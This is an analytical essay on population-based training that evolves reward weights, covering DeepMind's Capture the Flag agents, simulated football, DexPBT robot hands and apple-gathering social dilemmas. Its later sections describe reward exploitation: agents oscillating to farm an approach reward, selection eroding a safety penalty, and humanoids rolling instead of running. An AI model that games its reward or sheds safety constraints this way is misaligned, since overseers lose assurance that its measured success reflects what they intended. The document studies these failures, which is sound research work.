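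The human ratings come from 40 people with experience of first-person games, who played in five tournaments of eight people each. Each person warmed up with two games against the scripted bots that come with Quake, then played seven games with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, without knowing which were human and which were artificial. "Strong" means the best fifth of these players by their results in the same games, or about eight people.

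Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of FTW agents. Humans beat two FTW agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and those mixed pairs won 5% of the time.

Some of this advantage comes from reflexes and aim. By one measure, FTW responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for the humans, and 80% of its attempted tags succeeded, compared with 48% of theirs. The researchers tested how much aim mattered by randomly cancelling some of the agents' successful tags. With their accuracy cut to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of games against mid-level bots, compared with nearly 100% at full accuracy. Later, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

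Two professional games testers found a weakness in the FTW agents. Playing as a team and talking freely, they faced two agents on a single complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their flag runs to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

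The preprint's main text reports only the 25%, "even after twelve hours of practice", and leaves the wins on the fixed map to the supplement. The journal version did the same, as the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum pointed out. FTW was hard to beat for anyone who had to improvise, but it had habits that a patient opponent could learn. Its training did little to discourage predictable routes, because its opponents met it on different maps and could not study it on any one of them.

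### Quake points against evolved weights

To find out which parts of FTW made it strong, Jaderberg and colleagues ran ablations, training simpler versions with one component removed at a time. The clearest numbers come from a side test called fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents in which two copies of the same agent capture as many flags as they can. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch, and the averages cover 10,000 matches.

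| Version | Trains with | Reward | Two-speed memory | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play + reward shaping | Copies of itself | Quake points | No | 9 |
| PBT + reward shaping | A population | Quake points | No | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | A population | Evolved weights | No | 23 |
| FTW | A population | Evolved weights | Yes | 37 |

"Temporal hierarchy" is the paper's name for the two-speed memory. Each row changes one component of the row above, and each change multiplies the score by about 1.6. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the reward, because both versions have the same network and matchmaking, and PBT tunes the learning rate and similar settings in both. Replacing the Quake points with evolved weights raised the score from 14 flags to 23, a gain of 64%. The scripted bots also scored 14.

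This is the best evidence in the paper that evolved rewards helped, but fetch is a limited test of them. It has no opponents, so nobody can tag anyone, steal a flag or need to return one. Only four of the 13 events can occur: a pick-up or a capture, by the player or by its teammate. The two weights that roughly doubled during training were for tagging and for the opponents' captures, neither of which can happen in fetch. The extra nine flags therefore measure how well the agents find their way around, carry flags and share the work, but not the defensive play that the paper links to the evolved penalty.

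The 10,000 matches make the averages precise for these particular agents, but playing more matches with them wouldn't measure how much the result depends on luck in one training run. Another population with different starting weights might have reached 18 flags or 28.

The baseline in this comparison is also weaker than it sounds. A caption in the main text describes its rewards as "hand tuned", but the supplement identifies them as the game's default points. Using the defaults was reasonable because nobody could accuse the researchers of picking bad values on purpose. Still, Quake's designers didn't set those points to train agents, and someone tuning rewards by hand for that purpose would surely have added a penalty for letting the opponents score.

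### A richer reward or an evolved one?

An FTW agent's reward weights can evolve, but they also cover more events from the start than Quake's points do. Quake gives zero points for seven of the 13 events, while an FTW agent starts with a reward or penalty for all of them, including when it drops the flag, when its teammate picks one up and when the opponents score. An agent with such a reward might have beaten the Quake-points agent even if PBT had never changed the weights.

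The richer reward may also give the agent extra information during the game, because FTW's network receives the previous step's reward as an input alongside the picture. If the opponents pick up the flag at the far end of the map, an agent with a weight of −2 on that event receives −2 as input one step later, whereas an agent rewarded with Quake points receives 0. The screen also shows the status of the flags, but the agent has to learn to read it from a tiny image. If the version without the two-speed memory has the same input, part of its advantage could come from having more information about the match, apart from any effect of the reward on learning.

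Variety is another possible cause. Thirty agents with different reward tables probably play in more varied ways than 30 with identical ones, and so give one another a wider range of partners and opponents to learn from. Some of the random tables will also be better than others from the start, and copying can spread a good one through the population without mutation.

Telling these explanations apart would take several intermediate experiments. The table starts with the Quake-points agent, adds one component at a time, and ends with the evolved version.

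| Reward weights | What this adds to the row above | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Quake points, fixed | | 14 |
| 1 or −1 for every event, fixed | Feedback on all 13 events | No experiment |
| Random sizes, fixed for each agent | Different rewards for different agents | No experiment |
| Random sizes, copied but never mutated | Selection among the 30 starting tables | No experiment |
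| Random sizes, copied and mutated | Mutation | 23 |

In the third row, a weak agent would copy a strong agent's policy but keep its own reward table. The paper's list of ablations has only five versions: the four in the fetch results and one trained on match results alone. None of them has random but fixed weights. Jaderberg and colleagues had run controls of this kind for ordinary settings in 2017 but did not repeat them for rewards, perhaps because each run would have meant training another 30 agents for two billion steps each.

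The nine extra flags could therefore come mostly from evolution or hardly at all. The fetch test gives one reason to doubt that richer feedback explains the whole gain, because only one of the seven events that Quake leaves at zero, a teammate's pick-up, can happen in fetch. Being penalised for the opponents' captures, for instance, does not obviously make an agent faster at bringing home flags when there are no opponents. Richer feedback could still have helped indirectly, since an agent that receives more frequent rewards may learn sooner to recognise flags, bases and corridors. The safest conclusion is that FTW's whole procedure for setting rewards worked better than the default points. The experiment can't show whether the weights had to evolve.

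*Sample Factory* (2020), a system for fast training on a single computer, later used a similar set-up but did not settle how much evolving the reward weights helps. It trained eight agents to fight one-against-one duels in the video game Doom. Each agent's reward came from game events, with bonuses for a kill or a new weapon and penalties for dying or losing armour. Every five million frames, PBT mutated the weights of these events, along with the learning rate and other settings, in the bottom 70% of the population. An agent copied the best agent if its own win rate was less than half the best agent's.

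In 100 matches against an agent that had trained on scripted bots, the best of these agents won 78, lost 3 and tied the rest. PBT had trained both agents, but they practised against different opponents, and PBT selected one for winning and the other for its number of kills. The result is evidence that training against learning opponents helps, but it doesn't show how much the changing reward weights contributed.

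### "Single bits of feedback"

According to the 2018 paper, FTW's skill came from "solely multi-agent interaction and single bits of feedback about game outcomes". In DeepMind's post, the agents learn from "a single reinforcement signal per match", which is whether their team won. These descriptions make it sound as if the agents learned a complex game from wins and losses alone.

Read literally, that is wrong, because in the researchers' own ablation the agent that received only one signal per match learned nothing. FTW got feedback far more often. If its team captures 16 flags in a match, the team must also make at least 16 pick-ups, and FTW gets a reward for each of these events whether it or its teammate was responsible. That makes at least 32 rewards before counting any tags, returns or captures by the other side. The abstract's description of the agent's input as "only pixels and game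 points" is more accurate.

The researchers also chose the sign of each event's reward, and gave every agent the same sensible combination. With 13 events, there are $2^{13}=8192$ possible combinations of plus and minus. If the signs had been random, the chance that even one of the 30 agents started with the sensible combination would have been about 1 in 270. Evolution could not have corrected wrong signs, because mutation in this experiment never changes a sign and copying never mixes two tables. A few wrong signs on unimportant events might have done little damage, but penalizing every agent for capturing the flag would have seriously harmed training.

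This gave the agents little help by the standards of the field. Any description of the game would mention these events, and someone who had read the rules could quickly fill in the signs. It is hard for a person to choose the sizes, such as whether a pick-up should be worth a tenth of a capture or half of one, and whether that should change as the agent improves. PBT chose the sizes using only the results of matches, since the Elo ratings that decide which agents copy which contain no other information. The phrase about single bits therefore fairly describes how the 13 sizes evolved, though not how the policies learned.

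The paper also claims that its method removes the need for manual reward shaping, which goes too far for the same reason. The researchers still did part of the shaping themselves by deciding which events to reward or penalize. The post gives "capturing a flag" as an example of an internal goal that agents generate for themselves, but the researchers had listed it as a rewarded event before the first match. Some newer systems automate the list as well. For example, *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses language models to write whole reward programs.

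## Simulated football and robot hands: when evolved weights help and when they do not

The evolution of reward weights is easier to follow in DeepMind's first football project than in Capture the Flag, because the football agents had only four reward components. Liu and colleagues plotted how the importance of these components changed during training.

Each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Two teams of two play for up to 45 seconds, and the first goal ends the match. Players choose a new action every 0.05 seconds, so a match has at most 900 steps.

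### Four rewards, each with its own discount

With the four components written out, the inner objective is

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\Big[\alpha_1\gamma_1^{t}\,G_t-\alpha_2\gamma_2^{t}\,C_t+\alpha_3\gamma_3^{t}\max(0,u_t)+\alpha_4\gamma_4^{t}\,v_t\Big]$$

$G_t$ is 1 when the player's team scores, and $C_t$ is 1 when it concedes. $u_t$ is the player's speed towards the ball, and $v_t$ is the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal. PBT evolves all four weights $\alpha$ and all four discount factors $\gamma$.

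A player can exploit the reward for approaching the ball by running back and forth, because it gains by running towards the ball and loses nothing by running away. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles because its reward had the same flaw. The reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal is safer, because it becomes negative when the ball rolls back. Apart from discounting, this reward adds up to how much closer the ball has moved to the opponents' goal, so kicking it back and forth earns nothing.

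Separate discount factors limit the damage that the first of these rewards can do. Suppose a player could either chase the ball at a steady speed or wait five seconds (100 steps) in open space for a pass. With $\gamma=0.999$ for every component, a player that waits gives up the equivalent of 95 steps of chasing reward. If $\gamma_3$ alone is 0.9, it gives up only 10. The goal reward can keep its discount factor of 0.999, so a goal 15 seconds away still has 74% of its value, whereas it would have practically none if every component used 0.9.

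A short horizon also makes learning easier, because the agent has to predict its reward for chasing the ball only a second or so ahead. The evolved discount factors fit this pattern, rising for goals, conceded goals and the ball's speed towards goal, while the one for approaching the ball soon settled at a value that favoured short-term returns.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

The weight on approaching the ball fell quickly once players had learned to move. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early in training and grew again near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the agents learning to score before learning to defend.

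Since the first goal ends the match, the weights on scoring and conceding determine how much risk a player should take. A player with no penalty for conceding is indifferent between a draw and a loss. Suppose careful play gives a 20% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, while all-out attack gives 30% and 50%. Without the penalty, the player should attack. But the Elo rating that PBT uses as fitness counts a draw as half a win, so careful play has an average score of 0.5 and attack only 0.4. A tiny penalty may do little harm while opponents can barely aim, but it should do more once they can score in an undefended goal. The penalty for conceding also grew in Capture the Flag.

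The players' behaviour changed in the same direction as the weights. Their average speed towards the ball rose early and then declined. The share of time teammates spent at least five metres apart fell while both crowded the ball, and later recovered. Passes did not become more common overall, but passes of more than ten metres did, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance.

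Liu and colleagues also tested the agents in a situation where passing should help. One player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of it, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. They ran 100 trials for each teammate position and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds. After 5 billion training steps, the agent made no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while the opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the same agent's passes had risen to 76 and 56, and interceptions had fallen to 24 and 27. Some of the 31 early passes were probably accidents, because the player always tried to dribble at that stage.

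None of the four components rewards passing, so this is good evidence that teamwork can develop without a reward for it. It is weaker evidence that the evolving weights produced the teamwork. A lower weight on approaching the ball frees a player to wait for a pass, but the players also faced better opponents and had 75 billion more steps to learn what leads to goals.

### No run with fixed shaping weights

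The obvious way to separate these causes would be to train a population with the same four rewards and never change their weights. Liu and colleagues' ablations do not include such a run:

| Rewards | Without evolution | With evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Goals scored and conceded only | Tested | Tested |
| The same plus the two speed rewards | Not tested | Tested |

The top row shows that evolution helped. Performance improved quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps, but those agents had no speed rewards to tune. The right-hand column shows that the speed rewards helped, since agents that had them soon started beating an opponent that moved at random. Liu and colleagues add that evolving the weights makes shaping rewards less likely to produce poor policies. That is plausible, but they would have needed the missing run to show it.

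The football experiments also tested separate discount factors for each reward component, with mixed results. Agents with separate discounts reached an average lead of 0.2 goals over a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for agents without them, but the agents with separate discounts finished slightly behind. Of two teams that differed only in this feature, the one with separate discounts rated higher in a tournament of 50,000 matches between trained teams. Its network also estimated the future return of each component separately, which may have helped it learn even if the discounts had not evolved.

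### Two extra rewards for teamwork

In the later football project, Liu and colleagues used humanoid players and gave PBT more weights to search. Each player had 56 controllable joint movements. The players learned how to move from 105 minutes of recorded human motion, then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. In the full game, they trained on a reward like that of the simpler players, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour learned in the drills. PBT evolved the reward weights, the discount factors, the size of the penalty and the influence of each drill.

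Teamwork again developed without a direct reward. By the end of training, exactly one member of a team was within two metres of the ball more than 85% of the time, and about 40% of passes travelled more than ten metres.

The researchers then tried to encourage teamwork by adding two rewards, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. They trained three populations of 16 agents with these rewards and three without them. The players trained with the extra rewards were generally worse. The best of them ran, got up after falls and controlled the ball about as well as the best player trained without them, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower.

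This looks like a failure of the search. PBT could have reduced the two new weights to almost zero, which would have given the players practically the standard reward. The best setting of the larger set of weights therefore can't be noticeably worse than the best setting of the smaller set. Singh and colleagues made the same argument about optimal rewards. Liu and colleagues suspect that 16 agents were too few to search the larger set.

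Some rough arithmetic supports them. If each weight could only be high or low, four weights would have 16 combinations, one for each agent, and six weights would have 64. Each new reward also brings its own discount factor, so the number of settings that describe the reward rises from 8 to 12. PBT evaluates all of them with one fitness score. At the 2019 project's mutation rate of 10%, when one setting mutates, the chance that no other does is 48% with 8 settings and 31% with 12. With 12 settings, a helpful change would therefore more often come with another change that might cancel its benefit.

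Removing a bad reward is also slow. The 2019 mutations change a weight by 20%, so reducing it to a tenth of its size takes ten or eleven decreases with no increases in between. Meanwhile, the players keep training on the bad reward.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because the 30 Capture the Flag agents each had 13 weights and still became strong. Those weights applied to events in the game's scoring, and rough values may have been good enough for most of them. A reward for kicking to a teammate competes directly with shooting, so its size matters more. Liu and colleagues could have tested their suspicion by training a larger population on the same six rewards, but they did not report such a run.

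In two other versions of the humanoid experiment, PBT could not make up for missing speed rewards or missing drills. Players trained without the two speed rewards learned to score but could not get up after a fall. Players trained with those rewards but without the drills rolled across the pitch in two of three populations, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. PBT was adjusting the reward weights throughout, but no population escaped these habits. The copy step can spread only behaviour that some agent has already learned, and rolling probably won more matches than a clumsy first attempt at running.

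### DexPBT's evolved robot rewards

Robotics is a different test because a robot hand can be scored on its task without an opponent. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated four-fingered hand on a robot arm to pick up objects, throw them into a container, or move them to a series of target positions and orientations. In some versions, two arms had to pass the object between them.

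The robot-hand experiments mutated reward weights along with learning settings such as the discount factor. The reward has five evolved numbers, one for each stage of the task and one for each of two bonuses. Unlike the football reward for approaching the ball, it is given only for new progress. For example, moving the hand towards the object earns a reward only if the hand gets closer than it has been before in that attempt, so the robot gains nothing by backing off and approaching again.

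Fitness depends on $N$, the number of targets the robot reaches in a row, up to 50. Early in training, an object counts as on target if it is within $\varepsilon_0=7.5$ cm. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ tightens as an agent improves, down to $\varepsilon^*=1$ cm for the tasks that require precision. Since ten successes at 7.5 cm are easier than ten at 1 cm, the score includes both numbers:

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon^*}+0.01N & \text{if }\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*\\[2mm]1+N & \text{if }\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*\end{cases}$$

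An agent with ten successes at 4 cm scores 0.64, and one with ten at 1 cm scores 11. As in Capture the Flag, the fitness does not depend directly on the reward weights.

PBT with eight agents beat the best of eight separate runs on every task. The separate runs used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the same total computing power and no copying or mutation. On the one-armed reorientation task, none of the separate runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. On the two-armed version, the best PBT agent reached almost 40 targets in a row.

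Larger populations did better still, and with 32 agents the best one-armed robot passed 42 targets. This fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion about small populations, although every agent in the larger populations also trained for twice as long as agents in the population of eight. The best of the 32 had evolved a higher discount factor and used a slower, safer method. For some reorientations, it put the object down on the table, turned it and picked it up again. An agent with a higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, so it has more reason to avoid dropping the object, which ends the run.

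The published values for one successful agent give little reason to credit the reward weights. They come from the best agent in a two-armed reorientation experiment:

| Reward | Start | Evolved | Change | Change relative to target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand closer to the object | 50 | 74.8 | +50% | +13% |
| Lifting the object | 20 | 22.1 | +11% | −16% |
| Bonus for lifting it above 15 cm | 300 | 414.4 | +38% | +4% |
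| Moving the object closer to the target | 200 | 263.5 | +32% | 0% |
| Bonus for reaching the target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | +32% | |

All five numbers rose by roughly the same proportion. Petrenko and colleagues normalised the returns so that the overall scale of the rewards would not affect learning, so the ratios in the last column are what matter. These differ from the starting values by at most 16%, whereas a single mutation could change a weight by up to 50%. The growth may also have weakened the relative effect of a separate penalty for fast joint movements, which was not among the evolved numbers. Apart from that, the robot finished with nearly the same reward function that the researchers had written by hand.

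Some of its learning settings changed much more. The clipping limit, which restricts how far one update can move the policy, rose from 0.1 to 0.256, and the number of passes over each batch of experience fell from two to one. The reward weights may have varied more in the middle of training, but the paper plots three learning settings over time and none of the reward weights. Perhaps the hand-written ratios were already good, or performance did not depend much on them.

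The comparison with separate runs can't settle this, because it changes three things at once: agents copy policies, mutate learning settings and mutate reward weights. Copying can help a great deal by itself. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a version of PBT in which eight PPO learners copy one another's networks but never change any settings, and the final agent is the average of all eight networks. The learners split the training budget of one ordinary run. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, this method scored 0.98, where 1 is the best result of any run. A lone learner given one member's share of the budget, an eighth of the updates, scored 0.77. Copying and averaging therefore made up most of the difference between the lone learner and the best run, without any mutation.

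### Later robotics work

DexPBT seems to have had few successors that evolve reward weights. NVIDIA built a version of DexPBT's method into its robot simulator, Isaac Lab. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports that eight workers, each with one or two graphics processors, reproduced DexPBT's reorientation task in about 16 hours. Isaac Lab's PBT mutates only the settings that the user lists. The example in the official guide, *Population Based Training*, lists eight learning settings and no reward weights. The example also ranks agents by consecutive successes, as DexPBT does once agents reach the final tolerance.

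In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) made the same choice on a much larger scale. They trained 16 policies in parallel to pick up objects with a robot hand and move them into a given position. For one of their two robots, this took the equivalent of 228 years of simulated practice. PBT mutated ten learning settings but did not change the reward. It ranked policies by their success rate instead of their shaped reward, whose size can change for reasons unrelated to progress on the task.

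When Lee and colleagues later trained the robots to insert pegs into holes, they changed the reward by hand, setting two contact penalties to zero because a robot can't insert a peg without touching things. A person can see this immediately, but PBT would have had to arrive at the same change through many small reductions.

Robotics researchers also have a simpler way to choose reward weights when there are only a few. For robots learning to walk, *ECo-MoE* (2026) fixed the weight on forward movement at 1 and tried a range of values for the weights on standing, body height and smooth movement. But a sweep like this would miss any benefit from changing the weights during training.

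According to *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation* (2024), population methods remained largely unexplored in robotics mainly because older simulators needed more computing time for every added agent. Current simulators make it practical to test directly whether evolving the reward weights helps. Someone could run the 16-hour Isaac Lab task several times with DexPBT's five reward weights on the mutation list and several times with them off it.

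## How the outer objective decides what agents come to value

In Capture the Flag and football, one team's win is the other's loss, so a team's success is easy to define. In the social-dilemma games of Wang and colleagues, five players can do well or badly together, so the researchers had to decide whose success should make a reward spread. They ran the same kind of evolution under several arrangements, some of which produced cooperation while others produced groups that collected no apples.

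### Two games about apples

Both games take place on a grid, last 1,000 steps and give a player one point for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in an aquifer elsewhere on the map, which slows their growth and eventually stops it. Every match begins with no apples and none growing. Players can clean the aquifer, but cleaning earns no points and keeps them away from the field, where others collect the apples that result.

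In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. A player that leaves some apples on a patch helps the group later, unless someone else takes them first. In both games, a player can also tag another player, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

Each agent trains on the game's points plus an extra reward from a small neural network:

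$$r_i=r_i^{E}+u_i,\qquad u_i=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i+\mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $r_i^E$ is the points that player $i$ has just scored and $u_i$ is the extra reward. The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ has five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. In the version that worked best, each number is a fading total of a player's recent points:

$$e_j^{t}=0.975\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^{E,t}$$

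The network has two hidden nodes. Each computes a weighted sum of the five totals, with weights from $\mathbf{W}$, and adds an offset from $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ replaces a negative result with zero. The two output weights in $\mathbf{v}$ determine whether each node adds to the agent's reward or subtracts from it.

Suppose one node has a weight of 1 on another player's total and an output weight of $v$. When that player eats an apple, its total rises by 1 and then fades by 2.5% per step, so the agent keeps receiving a reward for the same apple. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, these rewards are together worth about $29v$. At $v=0.035$, the agent values the other player's apple as much as one of its own. At $v=-0.035$, it loses as much when the other player eats an apple as it gains from eating one itself. A single mutation moves a parameter by 0.1, so one mutation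 can make an indifferent agent value another's apple almost three times as much as its own.

### Who shares a network, and who plays with whom

Wang and colleagues varied three things besides the game. An agent could have no reward network, a network of its own, or one that it shared with the other four players in the match. Its fellow players could be drawn at random from the population of 50 or chosen for having a similar record of cooperation. The network's inputs could be the players' recent points, as above, or the points they expected to score.

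An agent's own network spread according to that agent's points. For each match, the procedure drew one shared network from a separate population, gave it to all five players and scored it by their total points. The table covers networks that used recent points. It describes most scores in words because the paper gives exact totals only for agents without a network and plots the others as curves.

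| Reward network | Fellow players | Group's score in Cleanup | Group's score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Similar cooperation record | Same as the row above | Same as the row above |
| Own | Random | No better than no network | Moderately better than no network |
| Own | Similar cooperation record | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as the row above | As high as the row above |

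In Harvest, the group scores 400 if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. The agents with shared networks also did as well as agents trained with a hand-built reward, even though no one had specified that inequality was bad. Edward Hughes and colleagues built that reward in 2018 to make agents averse to inequity. They penalized agents for having more or less than the others, and searched a grid of values for the sizes of those penalties.

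In Cleanup, one output weight of the final shared networks ended close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents in this game to find other players' rewards rewarding. They suggest that Harvest, where the two output weights had opposite signs, required a more complicated reward to keep players from stripping the patches. If so, it would have been hard to guess one good setting for both games in advance.

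The paper describes the networks that agents owned individually as having "evolved selfishly", but it gives the weights of only the shared networks. The selfishness is therefore an inference from how the groups behaved. In Harvest, agents with their own networks tagged each other more often than agents with the best shared networks did, which is some evidence for it. Tagging earns no points, so these agents may have gained internal reward from other players' losses. But shared networks that used players' expected future points instead of recent ones also led to more tagging, so selfish selection can't be the only cause.

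### Why a generous reward dies out

An example with invented numbers shows why individual fitness works against generosity. Suppose a player who cleans gives up 5 apples it could have picked, and its work produces 10 more apples, which the five players share equally. The cleaner gets 2 of them, so it is 3 apples worse off than if it had not cleaned, whatever the others do.

| Players who clean | Change for each cleaner | Change for each non-cleaner |
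|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| One | −3 | +2 |
| All five | +5 | |

With random matching, an agent whose reward network leads it to clean meets the same mix of fellow players, on average, as one whose network doesn't, so it averages 3 fewer apples. PBT copies the agent with more apples, along with its reward network, and repeats this until no agent cleans. Selecting for apples therefore leaves the agents with no gain, when each could have gained 5 apples.

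If cleaners play only with cleaners, they get 5 points and the others get 0, so the same selection rule now spreads the generous network. Fitness is still the individual's own points, but the outer objective has changed because it is an average over the players that the matchmaking rule selects.

Sharing a reward network has a similar effect. When all five players use the same network, none of them can gain by being less generous than the rest. Each player's expected score is then a fifth of the group's total, so selecting networks by one player's score would favour the same networks as selecting them by the total. This suggests that sharing mattered more than the change from individual to group fitness. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once and did not test agents with their own networks under group fitness.

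Some free riding remains under the shared arrangement because policies still spread according to individual points. The shared reward presumably makes up for this by training each copied policy to cooperate again.

Both solutions also depend on a choice that people make and evolution doesn't change. For the matching, the researchers had to define cooperation. In Cleanup they counted the steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest they measured how far its score fell below the group's average, so an agent that wandered about and found few apples also counted as cooperative. For the shared networks, they chose the group's total as the objective, which ignores how the apples are divided. A group in which one player does all the cleaning while four eat can have the same total as a group whose players take turns. Equality was high in Harvest but tended to be lower in Cleanup, even when the group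 did well.

### Elo depends on who is in the population

In two-team contests, winning is well defined in a single match, but an agent's chance of winning depends on its opponents. In PBT, those opponents come from a population that keeps changing as some agents are replaced with copies of others.

Elo condenses an agent's results into one number. It assumes that an agent that beats a strong opponent will also beat the agents that opponent beats. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo's predictions can fail when this assumption is false. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although each result is certain. The researchers also proved that ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. A rating therefore reflects an agent's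 average result against the opponents in the population. They warn that this can mislead population-based training, since adding copies of an opponent inflates the rating of any agent that beats it.

PBT routinely adds such copies. Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. With one of each, all three have equal ratings. If PBT then copies B, A has two opponents that it usually beats, while C has two that it usually loses to. Solving Balduzzi and colleagues' condition for these four agents puts A about 35 points above the Bs and the Bs about 35 points above C.

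These ratings give C an estimated 40% chance of beating A. The football project's rule lets an agent copy another if its estimated chance of beating that agent is below 47%, so C could now copy A's policy and reward weights, even though C wins 70% of their matches. If it did, no agent in the population would win most of its matches against A, and copies of A would have no opponent from which to learn how to deal with C's old policy.

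The football agents had such a cycle. To find good test opponents, Liu and colleagues ran a million matches between ten teams trained in different ways. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ranked B first of the ten, C second and A fifth. Liu and colleagues calculated that these ratings made B a 62% favourite against A, even though B struggled to beat A.

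Cycles also occur among strong Go programs. In Balduzzi and colleagues' data, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

### Nash averaging as the alternative

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy. The mixture of agents against which it rates everyone is the equilibrium of an imaginary game. Two people each choose an agent, or a lottery over several agents, and the one whose agent wins gets the point. In equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing the lottery. If more than one lottery has this property, the method uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. An agent's rating is then

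$$f_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j$$

$M_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s win rate against agent $j$, and $p_j$ is agent $j$'s share of the lottery.

In the example with two Bs, the lottery gives A and C a third each and each B a sixth. All four agents score 0.5, the same score as before PBT copied B, so C is no longer at a disadvantage. An agent that lost to everyone would have no share of the lottery, so beating it would not improve anyone's rating.

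Among the ten football teams, only A, B and C had a share in the lottery. This is also better evidence of a cycle than the percentages above, which count draws as successes. If one of the three had a winning record against both of the others, those two would have had no share.

The 2019 football project used Nash averaging only to evaluate finished agents. Using it as PBT's fitness measure, as Liu and colleagues did for the humanoid players, takes more data. Their 16 agents form 120 pairs, and the researchers kept a separate record for each pair, gradually reducing the weight of older results because the agents were still learning. Elo needs only one rating per agent, so it can work with fewer matches. Nash averaging also can't rank the best agents against each other, because every agent the lottery could pick scores exactly 0.5.

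The two measures can disagree about which agents are best. For example, the 2019 agent with separate discount factors came first in the tournament between trained agents but not against A, B and C. Liu and colleagues took the difference as a sign that their training population was less varied than the test opponents. If PBT had measured fitness against the test opponents, it might have spread different reward weights.

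*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out another limitation of Nash averaging. When programs are rated on a set of tasks, the equilibrium may put weight on only a few of them, and the evaluator can't give important tasks more weight. The same applies to opponents. If the equilibrium gives beginners no weight, the rating doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to play well with them.

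The method also works only when two sides have exactly opposed interests, so it could not have rated the apple players. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method's immunity to copied strategies to games with any number of players and partly shared interests. Their method finds the most stable equilibrium of a certain kind and rates each strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it.

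### What the fitness measure leaves out

A better rating method makes PBT a better judge of who wins, but it still judges nothing else. Let $F$ be an agent's measured fitness and $C$ the cost of its behaviour in everything the measure ignores, in the same units. People care about $V=F-C$. When a mutation changes the reward weights, the value to people changes by

$$\Delta V=\Delta F-\Delta C$$

The copy step responds only to $\Delta F$, so a weight that raises the win rate by 2 points tends to spread no matter how much harm it does that $F$ doesn't measure. Running PBT for longer or with more agents doesn't help, because that only makes PBT better at finding weights that raise $F$.

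If the outer objective omits a concern, adding it to the internal reward doesn't solve the problem when PBT can change its weight. Suppose the outer objective counts only finished tasks, and designers give a robot an internal penalty of 1 for knocking things over. The penalty makes the robot cautious and slows it down. Agents with a smaller penalty finish more tasks, so PBT copies them. Ten cuts of 20% reduce the penalty to about 0.11. Designers can prevent PBT from changing the penalty, but PBT can still weaken its effect by raising the other weights.

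Leaving something people care about out of the measured score is harmful when pursuing it would lower that score. Passing between teammates, by contrast, helps a football team win, and it developed although neither the reward nor the fitness measure included it.

In a few documented cases, all mild, an automated search over reward weights produced something its designers didn't want. One is the unequal groups in Cleanup. Another is the humanoid footballers that trained without the preparatory drills and ended up rolling across the pitch or falling on the ball. PBT selected agents by match results, which don't reflect whether a player stayed on its feet. The rolling probably came more from clumsy learning than from the reward weights, but the fitness measure didn't select against it.

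Petrenko and colleagues' robot hand may be a third case. Its fitness score didn't measure how roughly it moved, and as the bonus for reaching a target evolved, the fixed penalty for fast joint movements lost about a quarter of its weight relative to that bonus. This could be chance, and the paper doesn't report that the robot moved more roughly as a result. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it does serious damage.

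*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* adds a theoretical reason for concern. It finds that an agent can safely maximise a stand-in for the true reward only if the stand-in meets demanding standards, and that natural-looking ways of simplifying a reward often fail them. Leaving something out is a very common simplification, and a win rate leaves out nearly everything about how a team played.

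### Is a person with 13 weights any safer?

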